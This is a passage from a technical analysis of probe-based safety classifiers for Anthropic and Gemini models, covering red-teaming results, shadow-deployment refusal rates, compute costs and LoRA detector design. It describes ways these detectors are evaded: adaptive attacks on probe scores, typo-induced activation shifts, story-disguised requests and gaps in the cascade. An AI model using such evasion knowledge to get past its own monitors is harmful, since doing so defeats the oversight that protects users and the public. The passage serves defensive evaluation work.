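Comparing the last two rows is the closest these studies come to a production test of inheritance. Anthropic replaced a separate first-stage detector with a probe inside the guarded model, and the rate of vulnerabilities did not rise. But the rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the third row's campaign is the one with 560,000 queries, its rate corresponds to about five vulnerabilities. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time. The 95% interval for the final system is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all the older systems.

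Even that interval is calculated as if every query were an independent trial. The red-teamers averaged about 114 queries an hour, so many of the queries were probably small variations on one idea. Anthropic also changed the programme between campaigns. For the last two systems, red-teamers received sample questions and grading criteria, and four of the eight target questions were new. The probe's score also now contributes to the final decision in the second stage. The campaign is good evidence that the complete system is hard to defeat, but the results don't separate the probe's contribution from the external detector's, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not red-team a system in which the probe decided alone.

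### Live traffic

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the final system as a shadow deployment, scoring real Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on it, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. That refusal rate is five requests in 10,000, so if one request in 10,000 were harmful, at least four of the five refused would be harmless. This is far fewer than the hundred false alarms per harmful request that a false positive rate of 1% would produce.

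Anthropic announced this as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% it reported for its original detectors. The drop is 32% relative to the 0.073% for the older design in the table. The probe-based system also refused somewhat more than the two-stage system without a probe. The rates come from different periods, so changes in traffic may account for part of the difference.

The 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the single exchange detector. The saving over the earlier two-stage system is about eightfold. An offline experiment found a 100-fold saving relative to running the Haiku-based detector on everything, but that requires escalating only about 1% of exchanges. At the live rate of 5.5%, the compute formula gives a saving of about 18-fold. Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1% of the guarded model's compute for Claude Opus 4.0, which fits the table, since 3.5%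 of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%.

Anthropic seems to have kept the design. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, use a probe that runs on all traffic and escalates to a trained language model.

A detector also protects only the traffic it checks, whichever backbone it uses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found during red-teaming that faults in the surrounding software could let attacks through however good the classifier was. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological-weapons classifiers had not covered contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026.

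### Direct attacks on a probe

Anthropic's claim that probes are harder to fool needs a test in which the attacker targets the probe itself. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) includes such a test for much simpler probes, which monitor the start of the answer in Llama and Mistral models. The Llama probe caught every attack of two adaptive kinds. Of the attacks chosen to lower its own score, it caught only 65%, and 30% still succeeded. The Mistral probe caught no adaptive attacks. On another kind of attack, the Llama probe stopped every attack but also every harmless prompt with the same form, so its perfect catch rate doesn't show that it can tell the two apart.

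These probes do not use averaging or all layers, as Anthropic's do, so their failures do not directly show that Anthropic's would fail. But they show that running inside the guarded model gives a probe no general protection against an attacker who targets its score.

Probes can also fail where the guarded model does not. *Latent Undertow* (2026) examined ordinary typing errors, which leave a model's understanding of a request largely intact but shift the activations that probes use. The shift is large at the misspelled token and fades quickly over the following tokens. A probe that reads a single token could therefore misjudge a request if the error falls at or just before that token, while one that combines many tokens should be less exposed. Probes do not inherit this weakness from the model, but for a harmful request it may be just as serious as an inherited one, because the model can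 still answer.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind has since deployed. Security questions are a hard test because defenders and attackers ask for similar things. The probes used activations from the middle layer and were trained on only 3,175 prompts.

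The selected probe passes each token's activations through a small network. Ten attention heads then compute weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and the window with the highest average determines the score. A variant uses each head's highest-scoring token instead of windows. The table compares both probes with Gemini models that were simply told to classify the prompt.

| | Selected probe | Single-token variant | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
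|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| False positives, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Misses, plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Misses, conversations that turn harmful gradually | 26.3% | 22.0% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Misses, publicly known attack methods | 2.4% | 3.6% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Misses, requests disguised by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5% | 23.0% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

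The selected probe did well on known attack methods and badly on requests that another model had worked into a story. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar contrast, and their detector performed worst on persuasive rewording.

The single-token variant missed about half as many of the disguised requests as the selected probe. Both use the same layer's activations, so a detector on that backbone can catch about half of the requests that the selected probe missed. The variant's extra false alarms on security questions may account for some of the gain, but much of the selected probe's weakness seems to come from how it combines the tokens. Developers can fix such a weakness without changing the backbone.

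Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to act as a detector, has exactly the same weights as the model it guards, and it missed fewer disguised requests than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence against inheritance, because Pro was the more lenient classifier throughout and had also written the disguises. Pro disguised each request once, without feedback from the probe, so the test was not strictly adaptive. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

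They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe clears prompts that score below one threshold, flags those that score above a second, and refers the rest to Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. By the formula, that cost means referring about 2% of prompts. The best result came from referring about 8%, though the error bars of most settings overlap. A prompt that the probe confidently clears never reaches Flash, so this design has the same weak point as Anthropic's.

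### Using these results for LoRA detectors

The retrained final layer is the closest of these detectors to an adapter because it also adds a small set of trained weights to a fixed backbone. Its success is consistent with the LoRA-Guard ablation, in which a new output head alone ranked items nearly as well as the full adapter. Both results suggest that a LoRA detector on a capable backbone can be accurate without changing the backbone much. They also raise the question of whether LoRA justifies a second pass through the backbone, since a probe, a side adapter or a retrained layer avoids that pass.

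One answer is to use LoRA only as the second stage, behind a probe that escalates 5% of traffic. With a LoRA detector on the guarded model's backbone, the total compute overhead would be 5.1%, as in the example above, and the detector would add little memory. Anthropic's second stage is a smaller model, which needs less computation per check but has to be kept in memory alongside the guarded model.

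Using LoRA as the second stage would save memory but might weaken security, because both detectors and the guarded model would depend on one backbone. Anthropic measured the benefit of combining a probe with a second stage that runs on a different model, so the result may not hold for LoRA. The two detectors' errors might still differ enough for the combination to help, since the method seemed to matter more than the backbone in Anthropic's comparison. A developer could check this by training a LoRA detector and an external one on the same data, then counting how many attacks each catches among those the probe scores too low.

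The red-teaming results apply least to a LoRA detector on a phone. Anthropic's attackers could not download the guarded model or the probe, and had to learn from the system's responses. An attacker with the detector on a phone would have its weights and could make unlimited attempts in private. The finding of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries to a remote service therefore can't be used to estimate how long such a detector would withstand attack.
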